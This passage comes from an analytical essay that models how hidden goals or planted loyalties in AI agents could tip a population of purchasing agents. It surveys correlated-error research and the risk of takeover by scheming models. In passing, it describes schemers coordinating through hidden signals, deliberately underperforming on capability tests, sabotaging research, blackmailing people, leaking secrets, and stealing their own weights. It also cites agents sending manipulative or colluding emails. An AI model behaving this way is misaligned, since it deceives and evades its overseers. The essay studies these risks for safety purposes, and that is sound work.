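The loss of agreement could also be partly an artifact of how the researchers measured it. They counted a run as agreement if the standard deviation of confidence was below 0.12. If they included the stubborn agents in that calculation, having 10% of agents at 0.95 would push the standard deviation above 0.12 whenever the rest shared a confidence below 0.55. A population could then fail the test even though all its persuadable agents agreed with one another.

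The paper's title seems to contradict the finding that well-connected zealots need only 3%, but the paper's simulations compared whole networks and didn't vary the zealots' positions within them. The naming game also has a tipping point that a change of network can raise or lower, whereas the network has much less effect when a model's own drift largely decides where opinion ends up.

### Why the results differ

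The clearest conflict is over what happens after the zealots leave. The two experiments that tested it most directly differ in several ways:

| | De Marzo and colleagues | Magistrali and Shani |
|---|---|---|
| Persuadable agents | 50, on one of nine models | 6 to 12, on Llama 3.1 8B |
| What an agent sees | Everyone's current opinion | Its last five encounters |
| Reward for agreeing | None | 100 points, or minus 50 for disagreeing |
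| Randomness setting (temperature) | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Subject | Two opposed opinions with no context | An alert with evidence attached |

The choice of model is probably the most important difference. Among the nine models De Marzo and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 8B conformed weakly and had few opinion pairs that could stay tipped. On the gender question where Gemma's agents could end up on either side, Llama's always returned to the side they leaned towards. So the theory that explains why Gemma's agents stay tipped also predicts that Llama's will often drift back.

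Magistrali and Shani's measurements agree with this. Each extra dismissal in an agent's memory raised its chance of dismissing the alert by at most 18 percentage points. With five places in memory, a one-point rise in the population's dismissal rate could raise an agent's own rate by at most about 0.9 points. A population can have two stable opinions only if this increase exceeds one point at some dismissal rate. The estimate is close to that limit, and its 95% interval, 0.78 to 1.02, includes it.

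The short memory can't be the whole explanation, because if agents simply followed the majority of their last five encounters, the feedback would reach almost 1.9 points and the population could stay tipped. The reward for agreeing should have worked against recovery, since it gave the agents that recovered an extra reason to conform.

Temperature might matter, because Magistrali and Shani calculated that at 0.5 or below, the maximum feedback would exceed one and their argument would no longer rule out a second stable opinion. They didn't run populations at those temperatures. De Marzo and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.1 to 0.5 with two larger models and found little change, which makes temperature a less likely explanation than the model. The evidence in the alert may also have anchored the agents, but neither experiment isolated its effect.

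Running the alert task with Gemma 3 27B would be a useful check. If its agents stayed tipped, the model would be the likely cause. If they drifted back, the task or the short memory would be the more likely cause.

### Scripted zealots and trained ones

All the zealots in these experiments were scripted. In the naming game they repeated one word, in the opinion lists they were fixed entries, and in the alert task they always took the same action. None was a model that had acquired a goal in training. The closest case is the agent that Ju and colleagues altered, but they implanted a false belief in it rather than a goal.

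A trained copy could be weaker than a script, because it might act on its goal only some of the time or give in when enough agents disagree. It could also be much more persuasive, because it can choose what to say. Magistrali and Shani have some evidence that giving reasons matters. In one test, three of the 12 agents (25%) were zealots introduced as senior experts. They raised the other agents' dismissal rate by 7 points when they gave no reasons, and by 21 points when they added one fixed sentence of justification. The comparison is rough, with four runs in the first case and eight in the second. But the sentence was the same every time and ignored whatever the other agents had said, while a copy of M could answer their objections.

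In the same test, letting honest agents share their reasons cancelled the zealots' effect, with dismissals falling by 2 points instead of rising by 21. For the other alert, sharing real reasons also reduced the zealots' influence, but it made agents dismiss the alert more often when there were no zealots. As a result, agents that shared real reasons reached the three-quarters mark sooner than agents that saw random words instead.

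These results don't show whether scripts overstate or understate the danger, but they suggest that a threshold measured with silent zealots is a poor estimate of the threshold for zealots that argue.

### When the other agents run on different models

The experiments also differ from the feared case in that the persuadable agents in each test all ran on one model, while the zealots could have been simple programs. In the feared case, the zealots run on M and the persuadable agents run on other models.

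The threshold depends on the agents that M's copies are trying to persuade, while M's own conformity affects whether those copies hold out. If M were Llama 3 and everyone else used Llama 2, the relevant thresholds would be Llama 2's 46% and 67%, not the 2% that tipped Llama 3. A 40% share of copies of M would then be too small to tip the population.

A varied group of persuadable agents may need fewer zealots to tip it than the average of what its members would need separately. For example, suppose the response curve has a conformity of 2, and half the persuadable agents lean towards A by 0.2 while the other half lean towards B by 0.2. Separately, the A-leaning agents would need 4% zealots and the B-leaning agents 28%, an average of 16%. Together they need only about 13%, because the A-leaning agents switch first and then add to the pressure on the rest. This calculation assumes that agents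 respond to a mixed crowd as they do to copies of their own model.

Different models may also share biases. De Marzo and colleagues found that the biases of most pairs of models were positively correlated across the 100 topics, most strongly within a family. The threshold could be low for many models at once if M's hidden goal matched a common bias, but M might need a majority if the goal went against one.

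There is little direct evidence on populations that mix different models. Ashery and colleagues leave them to future work. *Indirect tipping* warns that changing the mix of models could create new weaknesses, but each population it tested ran on a single model. Das and colleagues did test saved notes across models, but only with one agent reading another's notes, so their experiment gives no threshold for a population.

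A closer test would mix copies of a model trained to have a hidden loyalty, such as one of those Lamerton and Roger made, with agents that run on several different models. The loyal copies would make up 10%, 20% or 40% of each population. Each run would need to be repeated with the model from before loyalty training in place of the loyal copies, since its ordinary biases could also sway the other agents. The difference between the two runs would show how much of the shift came from the hidden loyalty. Removing the loyal copies halfway through would show whether the other agents shifted back.

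## Measuring how far different models fail together

Suppose the 1,000 purchasing agents run on five models from five companies, with 200 agents on each. A hidden goal in one model produces at most 200 zealots, unless other models have it too. Nobody seems to have measured how often different companies' models share hidden goals. Researchers have instead measured how often different models make the same mistakes, which is easier because benchmark questions have known answers.

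*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing a scoring rule can leave all its users worse off, even when the rule works as intended and each user has reason to choose it. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, using either their own rankings or a more accurate algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the firm that picks second gets the second name on the same list, whereas its own ranking would have given it an independent assessment of the candidates.

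*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) replies that someone could package many algorithms into one ensemble that performs at least as well as they do separately. This suggests the harm comes from losing independent judgements rather than from sharing a system. But an ensemble gains little if its members all make the same mistakes.

### When two models are both wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair, they took the questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer. Looking only at errors avoids treating two accurate models as alike just because both are usually right.

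| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The baseline in the last column assumes that models choose among the wrong answers at random. Helm's questions have three wrong answers each, so two such models would match a third of the time when both are wrong. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong answers, so on those the models would match a ninth of the time.

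On Helm, sharing a developer raised the matching rate by only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered much more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often than two average models. A buyer who picks the most accurate model from each of several companies could therefore get less variety than one who picks two average models from the same company. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 7 points, and sharing a base architecture added another 8.

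Models from different companies can also closely resemble each other. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. For two closely related Llama models from Meta, the figure was 97%. A high estimate of a model's deployment share should probably count pairs like text-unicorn and Palmyra as one model.

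Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so shared errors don't explain the whole difference. Giving firms recent models from five companies left slightly more applicants without interviews than choosing models at random, and having every firm use the same model left many more. In this test, the five companies' models failed together less often than copies of one model, but clearly more often than five independent models would.

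### Errors in forecasts

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 already-resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and they barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters.

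Five models with Spiro's average correlation of 0.77 would be worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent forecasters. Five people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 2.8.

The measure probably exaggerates how much the models have in common, because both models' errors are calculated from the same outcome. Suppose every question has a 30% chance of a yes answer, and two forecasters each independently say 10% or 50% at random. Their misjudgements are unrelated, but the correlation between their errors is 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.04), or 0.84, because both forecasts are too low whenever the answer is yes. So a correlation near 0.8 doesn't prove that models share a fault, and the human range, which comes from other research, may not be a fair comparison.

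The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared fault. All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A shared bias like this would push a group of agents one way, much as one-sided zealots do, although evidence could presumably correct it. The bias may come from human writing in the training data. Before ChatGPT's release, Metaculus forecasters were most biased on much the same topics as the models, but Spiro compared only five topics.

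### What counts as too much agreement

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* argues that models can seem to fail together because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each get 80% of questions right. If their errors are independent and all questions are equally hard, both will be wrong on 4% of them. Now suppose that half the questions are easy enough that both models get them all right, and that each model independently gets 60% of the others right. Each still scores 80%, but both are now wrong on 8% of all questions (half of 40% × 40%), twice as many as before, even though they have no particular fault in common.

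*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* tests this on data from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. Its baseline gives every answer option its own difficulty. Against this baseline, the excess correlation between models shrank substantially and became slightly negative for some pairs.

However, the difficulty estimates came from the models' own answers, so a blind spot shared by every model would be counted as a hard question. When the researchers analyzed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no correlation, but correlation appeared as they added models from other developers. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. They reach no conclusion about Helm, but on Hugging Face the models formed two clusters that seemed to reflect who had made them rather than which subjects they were good at. The researchers take this as evidence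 of some real monoculture.

The right baseline depends on what one wants to know. Adjusting for how hard the questions are makes sense when asking why two models agree. When estimating how likely five models are to fail at once, it makes more sense not to adjust, because a failure shared by all five does the same damage whatever the reason. Aligning an AI system is similar, because every developer faces the problem and nobody knows how hard it is.

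### Predicting which models will fail together

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict shared failures from ordinary writing. They gave 38 models the same benchmark questions five times each. For each pair of models, they calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer, out of all combinations of answers in which at least one was wrong. They corrected for chance using the two models' error rates and how strongly the other 36 models converged on the same wrong answers. On the corrected scale, 0 is what chance predicts and 1 is the maximum.

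Tieman and Markou made the predictions with a compression program, which shortens text by exploiting patterns in it. If two models' responses compress much better together than separately, the models probably write in similar ways. The researchers used responses to 100 open-ended prompts, and compared them with scrambled copies to remove the effect of which characters each model used.

Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer failures on ten separate benchmarks. The chance-corrected score fell from 0.167 for the most similar group of pairs to 0.086 for the most different, so even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance predicts. Comparing the meaning of the responses did not help predict shared failures, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two ends.

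The rank correlation between difference in writing and shared failure was −0.216 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. This explains only about 5% of the remaining variation, so the method can't show that a particular pair can safely be treated as independent. The chance correction also has the weakness that *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* describes, because a mistake common to all 38 models looks like a tempting wrong answer. But the method needs only a model's output, so outsiders could try it on models such as Space Bunny Alpha, whose developer is unknown.

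### Weaknesses that pass from teacher to student

Some models fail together because they learned from the same teacher model, a process called distillation. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) measured how many different attacks it takes to defeat a given share of a group of models, relative to the size of the group. A low number means the models share weaknesses. They compared the result with that of the same group before distillation.

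After the models had trained on a shared teacher's outputs, it took fewer attacks to make them fail together. In one group, this shared resistance fell faster than the models' average individual resistance, so testing each model separately would have understated the drop.

The models in these groups came from several developers, so a common teacher can reduce the variety that separate companies provide. Sharing a weakness to attack is different from sharing a goal, but Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also cite earlier research in which distillation passed on traits that weren't visible in the training data. If distillation can also pass on a hidden goal this way, one misaligned teacher could give that goal to several companies' models.

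### From shared mistakes to shared goals

Shared mistakes suggest that two models learned similar things from similar material, and the same process could give them similar goals, but the connection is loose. A model that answered every benchmark question correctly could still favour supplier A, though it would have no errors to compare with another model's. Error correlations will therefore be weaker evidence about goals as models improve. Two models could also pick up the same false beliefs from web text before their developers trained them towards different aims.

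To measure shared failures more closely, researchers could put models from different developers in the same situations and pick out the cases where two models both departed from their instructions. They could then count how often the two favoured the same party and compare that with how often models in general favour that party, since some parties may be easier to favour.

In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 2,583 emails between agents running competing vending-machine businesses in year-long simulations. About 12.6% of the emails contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats, though the study doesn't show whom this misbehaviour served. The rate varied from 3.5% to 38.1% among the 13 models, but the averages for Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models were all between 11% and 16%.

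The rates of different models from the same company had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, while the company averages had a standard deviation of about 2. Averages of around four models each would vary by about 5 points by chance even if the developer made no difference, so the results give no reason to think that switching to another company's models would help. But some models sent very few emails, and most of the offending emails contained false claims that may have been honest mistakes.

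The agents also affected one another. After receiving a misaligned email, an agent had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. So when several models misbehave in the same population, some of the correlation may come from their conversations rather than their training.

Models from different companies can also have similar preferences that nobody seems to have intended. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested 20 models from ten providers by having them choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. All 20 had similar preferences, including a strong aversion to uncomfortable truths, and the paper suggests that training objectives don't easily explain many of them. These preferences concern the model's own work, so they wouldn't necessarily make copies promote the same supplier. They may also depend on the job, since *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that changing the deployment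 context changed which countries models preferred.

### Planted loyalties and misalignment from training

A rogue employee who planted a secret loyalty in one company's model by tampering with its training data would have to do the same at four more companies to reach all five models. Other attackers would probably plant loyalties to other people or organizations. So if M is secretly loyal to supplier A, the other companies' models probably aren't.

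The exceptions involve a common source. A government might have agents inside several companies, or an attacker might plant material in public text that every developer uses. Several companies might also distil the same compromised model.

Accidental misalignment could affect several companies' models without an attacker reaching each one, because developers face much the same technical problem and tackle it with similar methods and data. They may all fail if the problem is very hard or all succeed if it is easy, while at intermediate difficulty one company could succeed where another fails. Nobody knows how hard the problem is, so finding that one company's model is misaligned should make people more worried about the others, even if the companies share no code.

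Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. They asked whether combining techniques adds protection, since ten techniques that always fail together are no safer than one.

Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model for answers that people prefer, and a variant uses another AI to give the feedback. Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model under a less capable supervisor. Dung and Mai judge that all three could fail under the same five conditions:

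- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it is aligned.
- Training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes the model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- The model behaves well in training but generalises dangerously to new situations.

The last condition threatens six of the seven techniques. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect it to be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies have an incentive to keep using the techniques that share weaknesses.

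Dung and Mai reached these ratings by argument rather than experiment, and they call the analysis exploratory. They also compared techniques rather than companies, so concluding that five companies using similar techniques could all fail for the same reason requires a further inference.

Even then, the five models might not have the same goal. Bad generalisation could lead one model to favour supplier A, which was always cheapest in its training records, and another to favour whichever supplier writes the longest product descriptions. The models are more likely to share a goal if the companies trained them on the same records, or if the training methods all rewarded the same unintended behaviour.

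### Three cases to keep apart

A risk calculation needs to distinguish models that are misaligned independently from models that are misaligned together, and to account for whether the latter share a goal. Suppose each of the five models now runs 100 of the 1,000 purchasing agents, the other 500 agents are persuadable, and every copy of a misaligned model always acts on its goal.

| Case | Example | Resulting zealots |
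|---|---|---|
| Misaligned independently | An employee plants a loyalty to A in one company's model, which tells us nothing about the other four | 100 for A, if no other model happens to be misaligned |
| Misaligned together, with different goals | The same training flaw leaves each model with a different favourite supplier | 100 for each of five suppliers |
| Misaligned together, with the same goal | All five models learned to favour A from one compromised teacher | 500 for A |

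A single supplier has enough zealots to reach the tipping threshold of 0.25 only in the third case. The second case can still do a lot of damage. In the voter model, the persuadable agents would end up divided evenly among the five suppliers, and no supplier would have won its share on merit.

Five models that each aimed for high scores on their own tasks would belong in the second case, unless favouring A happened to raise all their scores.

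Planted loyalties mostly fall under the first case, and accidental misalignment probably falls more often under the second. The third requires a common source or a training process that gives different developers' models the same goal. Evidence of correlated errors can make the first case less plausible, but it helps little in dividing the remaining probability between the other two. A single correlation figure would hide that division, so each case needs its own probability.

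## Calculating the risk with one model and with several

Splitting the 1,000 purchasing agents among several models makes it more likely that at least one model is misaligned, but each misaligned model then supplies fewer zealots. Splitting can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending mostly on the tipping threshold and on how strongly the models' failures are correlated.

### The average and the spread

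Assume that each model has the same probability *q* of being misaligned, that copies of a misaligned model always act on its goal (*e* = 1) and, for now, that all misaligned models share one goal. For each model, let *X* be 1 if the model is misaligned and 0 if it isn't. The average of *X* is *q*. Its variance is the average of *X*² minus the square of the average of *X*. Since *X*² = *X*, the variance is *q* − *q*², or *q*(1 − *q*).

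A model with share *s* adds *s* × *X* to the zealot fraction, so its contribution has an average of *s* × *q* and a variance of *s*² × *q*(1 − *q*). Averages always add up, and the shares sum to 1. The expected zealot fraction is therefore *q*, however many models there are. Variances also add up if the models are misaligned independently, which gives:

variance of *z* = *q*(1 − *q*) × the concentration index

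With *q* at 5%, these are the figures for 1,000 agents on models with equal shares:

| Models | Concentration index | Expected zealots | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 218 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 50 | 97 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 50 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 50 | 7 |

In the bottom row, every agent has its own model, so the row also describes 1,000 independently faulty agents. For them, 250 zealots would be 29 standard deviations above the average, and the chance of at least that many is less than one in 10⁹⁷. With one model the chance is 5%, because there are either 1,000 zealots or none. Monoculture doesn't change the average number of zealots, but it makes extreme outcomes much more likely.

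Economists use the same formula for a country's output. In *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, Gabaix (2011) calculates that if an economy had a million equal firms whose growth varied independently by about 12% a year, its total output would vary by only 0.012%. With the actual sizes of American firms in 2008, the figure is 0.63%, about fifty times as much, because a few firms are so large. Gabaix points out that when Walmart doubles its number of supermarkets, its percentage swings don't shrink as they would if the new shops were independent businesses. The new shops are subject to the same shocks as the rest of Walmart, much as new copies of M have the same goal as M.

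If every zealot did the same amount of harm, the expected damage would depend only on the average number of zealots, not on the number of models. But one large failure can do more harm than many small ones combined. Insurers face this problem with AI agents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's agent, but not an upstream failure that caused a thousand losses at once.

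There is a similar argument about hiring. Critics of monoculture worry that more people will be jobless if every employer uses the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* replies that with a fixed number of jobs and applicants, the number of jobless people is the same either way. Whether a whole social group is more likely to miss out depends on the algorithms. If each algorithm ranks some group last, using only one guarantees that a group gets no jobs, while using several might not. If no algorithm is that biased, one alone can't exclude a whole group, but several together still could.

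### The chance of reaching a threshold

Suppose it takes 25% zealots to tip the population, which is roughly the threshold Centola and colleagues found in people (tests on language-model agents have given thresholds from zero to the whole population). Keep *q* at 5% and *e* at 1, and let equally popular models be misaligned independently. These are the chances that the zealots for one position reach the threshold:

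| Models | Share of each | Misaligned models needed | Chance if they share a goal | Chance if their goals differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 33% | 1 | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 25% | 1 | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 20% | 2 | 2.3% | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 3 | 1.2% | 0 |
| 20 | 5% | 5 | 0.26% | 0 |

With four models or fewer, each runs at least a quarter of the agents, so one misaligned model is enough. The chance that at least one of *m* models is misaligned is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*, which grows with every model added. For four models it is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, nearly four times the 5% risk with one.

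*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies this formula to people who can each act alone, such as scientists deciding whether to publish a dangerous discovery. In one example, each person has about a 16% chance of mistaking a harmful action for a good one. With four such people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half.

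With five models, each share drops to 20%, so at least two models have to be misaligned to reach the threshold. The chance of that is 1 − 0.95⁵ − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or 2.3%. As the number of models grows further, the misaligned fraction settles near *q* by the law of large numbers, and here *q* is well below the threshold. *Jury Theorems* uses the same law to show that a large jury of independent voters will almost certainly reach the right verdict if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

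The risk falls unevenly as models are added, because the number of misaligned models needed goes up in steps. Two are enough for any number of models from five to eight, so the risk climbs from 2.3% with five models to 5.7% with eight, and that 5.7% is higher than the risk with a single model. With nine models, three are needed, and the risk drops to 0.8%.

A small change in the threshold can also change the risk a lot. Four equal models each hold exactly 25%, so if the threshold were 26% instead of 25%, two of them would have to be misaligned instead of one, and the risk would fall from 18.5% to 1.4%. Centola and colleagues' experiment was too small to measure the threshold that precisely.

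If the threshold is below *q*, adding models makes tipping more likely in the long run. Some language-model populations tip with 3% zealots. At that threshold, with *q* still at 5% and a shared goal, the risk is 5% with one model, 40% with ten and 88% with a hundred. With a thousand, tipping is close to certain, because the expected share of zealots, 5%, is above the threshold.

### Unequal shares

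Real shares are uneven. A common shortcut is to replace them with the number of equal shares that would give the same concentration index. *A two-Factor Asset Pricing Model* applies this to the stock market and finds that 7,000 to 8,000 stocks are as concentrated as 20 to 25 equal holdings.

The shortcut gives the right variance but not the right chance of reaching a threshold. The ten most-used models on OpenRouter on one day in October 2026 had an index of 0.17, the same as six equal models. Six equal models with *q* at 5% would reach a 25% threshold 3.3% of the time. But the most popular of the ten had 32% of the tokens, so it would reach the threshold alone 5% of the time, however varied the other nine were. Combinations of smaller models could also reach it, which raises the chance to about 5.5%. This estimate treats each version as a separate model and the ten as the whole population.

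### Different goals and shared failures

If each misaligned model has a different goal and five or more models have equal shares of the agents, no goal can reach a 25% threshold, because each has at most 20% of the agents behind it. With four or fewer models, one misaligned model is enough to reach the threshold. Different goals then help only when two or more models are misaligned, because zealots for rival suppliers obstruct one another.

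Now suppose that the models are either all misaligned or all aligned, and that they share a goal. The chance is then 5% however many models there are, because they behave like a single model. For ten models, this is higher than the 1.2% chance if they failed independently. For four, it is lower than the 18.5% chance with independent failures, because four models that always fail together have one opportunity to go wrong instead of four.

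If the models' failures are equally likely to be perfectly correlated or independent, the risk is 11.8% with four models and 3.1% with ten.

A correlation between models also limits what variety can do for the spread. If *r* is the correlation between any two models' misalignment and *H* is the concentration index, the variance becomes:

*q*(1 − *q*) × [*H* + *r*(1 − *H*)]

For ten equal models with a correlation of 0.3, the value in brackets is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.37, about the same as for 2.7 independent models. The standard deviation is then 133 agents, compared with 69 for ten independent models. At this correlation, the value in brackets can't fall below 0.3, however many models there are. Different companies' models share many mistakes, but that evidence doesn't give a value of *r* for misalignment, let alone the chance that misaligned models share a goal. Tieman and Markou recommend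 checking any measure of similarity against the failure that matters, since counting companies may overstate how varied a system is.

### Danger that grows gradually

A threshold treats 24% zealots as harmless and 25% as a disaster. *The Case for Mixed Deployment*, an online post about the risk of AI takeover, instead lets the danger grow gradually with the proportion of AIs that are scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while pursuing aims of their own. A 2026 follow-up by the same author gives this formula for the risk of takeover when there are many models:

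*p* · *c* · (1 − *ε*)^*η* + (1 − *p*) · *c* · *ε*^*η*

- *p* is the chance that the training the models have in common produces schemers.
- *ε* (epsilon) is the chance that any one model turns out the opposite way from what the common training produces. Each model has this chance independently.
- *c* is the chance of catastrophe if every model schemes.
- *η* (eta) sets how the danger grows. If a fraction *x* of the models scheme, the chance of catastrophe is *c* × *x*^*η*.

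The fraction of models that scheme is about 1 − *ε* if the common training is bad and about *ε* if it is good. The formula weights the danger in each case by the probability of that case.

When *η* is above 1, the danger curve is convex, so each additional schemer adds more danger than the one before. At *η* = 3, the danger when half the models scheme is an eighth of the danger when all of them do. When *η* is below 1, the curve is concave, and the first few schemers add the most danger.

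Suppose *p* is 10%, *c* is 1 and *η* is 3. With *ε* = 0, all the models turn out alike and the risk is 10%. With *ε* = 0.25, it is 0.1 × 0.75³ + 0.9 × 0.25³, or 5.6%. Other values give:

| *η* | *ε* = 0 | *ε* = 0.1 | *ε* = 0.25 | *ε* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 38% | 54% | 71% |
| 1 | 10% | 18% | 30% | 50% |
| 2 | 10% | 9% | 11% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 7.4% | 5.6% | 12.5% |

Even when the curve is convex, more variety lowers the risk only up to a point. The risk is lowest where (*ε* / (1 − *ε*))^(*η* − 1) equals *p* / (1 − *p*). For *η* = 3 the minimum is at *ε* = 0.25, and for *η* = 2 it is at *ε* = 0.1, where the risk has barely fallen.

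When *η* is 1, the risk rises in a straight line with the proportion of schemers, so only the average proportion matters. Variety still raises the risk from 10% to 18% because *ε* changes that average. If good training has a 90% probability, letting models depart from the result of training turns more aligned models into schemers, on average, than the reverse. At *ε* = 0.1, the expected proportion of schemers is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%.

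One can separate the two effects by lowering *p* as *ε* rises, so that the expected proportion stays at 10%. With *η* = 1, the risk then stays at 10% too. With *η* = 3, it falls to 4.8% at *ε* = 0.05, and to 0.1% at *ε* = 0.1, where the models are fully independent. So part of the harm from variety shown in the table comes from assuming that more varied models are also worse on average.

### How dangerous are a few misaligned models?

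*The Case for Mixed Deployment* predicts that the curve is convex, mainly because a few honest models could spoil a plot. They could expose the signals that schemers use to coordinate, or point out a backdoor hidden in code. They could also do their best on tests of dangerous abilities where schemers deliberately do badly, which would show people what such models can do. Even if two models accused each other of lying and nobody could tell which was right, people would learn that at least one of them was misaligned.

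A few schemers could also be almost as bad as many. One scheming model might leak secrets, blackmail someone or poison the training data of later models. Schemers might also sabotage research, and for some ways of dividing up the work, corrupting 5% of it might be enough. The author takes leaks, sabotage and blackmail most seriously but hopes that safeguards can deal with them. An intermediate case is one critical decision that goes to a randomly chosen AI. The risk then equals the proportion of schemers, so *η* is 1.

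A commenter on the post considers a misaligned AI trying to steal its own weights. If it would succeed 30% of the time when it runs everything, then a coin flip between an all-aligned and an all-misaligned deployment carries a 15% risk of theft. A half-and-half mixture is safer only if it brings the risk below 15%. The commenter thinks that giving the misaligned AI half as many opportunities would hardly reduce its chance of success. Having an aligned model watch it might help more, but the commenter isn't sure this would halve the risk.

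The tipping models give another reason to doubt an exponent of 3. At that exponent, a population in which 30% of the models scheme has only a 2.7% chance of catastrophe, but 30% is enough zealots to cross a 25% threshold if they share a goal. With *p* = 10% again and *ε* = 0.3, the formula gives a risk of 5.9%. With the threshold, tipping is almost certain, because at least 30% of the models scheme even when the common training is good.

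Honest models can report wrongdoing in the takeover scenario, whereas the persuadable agents in a tipping model can only listen and change their minds. A convex curve is therefore more plausible if the other purchasing agents can check prices and report a biased recommendation, but the threshold is probably the better guide if they mostly accept what they read.

The formula also assumes that schemers from different models are as dangerous together as copies of one model. *The Case for Mixed Deployment* makes the same simplification and calls it conservative, because different schemers may have incompatible goals and find it harder to coordinate. Another commenter asks what happens if their goals are similar and they collude.

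### Adding models that people trust less

So far every model has had the same *q*. In practice, someone who switches from one model to several may have to use models that are more likely to be misaligned. *The Case for Mixed Deployment* gives an example with one trusted model and nine suspicious ones. In the example, there is a 20% chance that all ten scheme and a 20% chance that none do. In the remaining 60% of cases, the trusted model schemes with probability 10% and each suspicious model, independently, with probability 20%.

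Using only the trusted model gives a risk of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 26%. At *η* = 5, the best mixture gives the trusted model about 19% of the work and lowers the risk to about 20%. The risk can hardly go lower, because no mixture helps if all ten models scheme. At *η* = 1, the same mixture has a risk of about 31%, and using only the trusted model is best.

Adding models can also raise the risk in the threshold model, even with much smaller numbers. Suppose M has a 5% chance of being misaligned, and a buyer replaces most of its copies so that M and four other models each run a fifth of the agents. If the other four each have a 10% chance, fail independently and would share M's goal, the risk that at least 25% of the agents are misaligned is 6.7%, compared with 5% if M ran them all. If the other four also had a 5% chance each, the risk would be 2.3%.

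### Which inputs matter most

Changing one assumption at a time shows where the answer is fragile:

| Change | One model | Four models | Ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*q* = 5%, *τ* = 25%, *e* = 1, independent, same goal) | 5% | 18.5% | 1.2% |
| *q* = 10% | 10% | 34.4% | 7.0% |
| *τ* = 10% | 5% | 18.5% | 40.1% |
| *τ* = 40% | 5% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| *e* = 0.5 | 5% | 1.4% | 0.006% |
| All models fail together | 5% | 5% | 5% |
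| Different goals | 5% | 18.5% | 0 |

With one model, *q* is nearly all that matters. The threshold is irrelevant unless *e* is below it. If M acted on its goal only 20% of the time, the zealot fraction could never exceed 20%, and no number of copies would reach 25%. (These rows use *z* = *s* × *e* and ignore the honest advice that a copy gives the rest of the time, which would lower the risk further.)

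With ten models, lowering the threshold from 25% to 10% raises the risk about 35-fold. There is a risk only if the models share a goal.

Researchers can measure the deployment share, the expression rate and the threshold, at least for a particular population and a known goal. The value of *q* is a guess, and so are *p*, *c*, *ε* and *η* in the takeover formula. The 5% and 10% used here are only illustrative.

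Developers mostly describe the probability of misalignment in words. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains the rating. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, undetected misalignment across many kinds of input, but it is less confident that it could limit the damage if they did. A commenter on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* also thought it "very unlikely" that current AIs were scheming.

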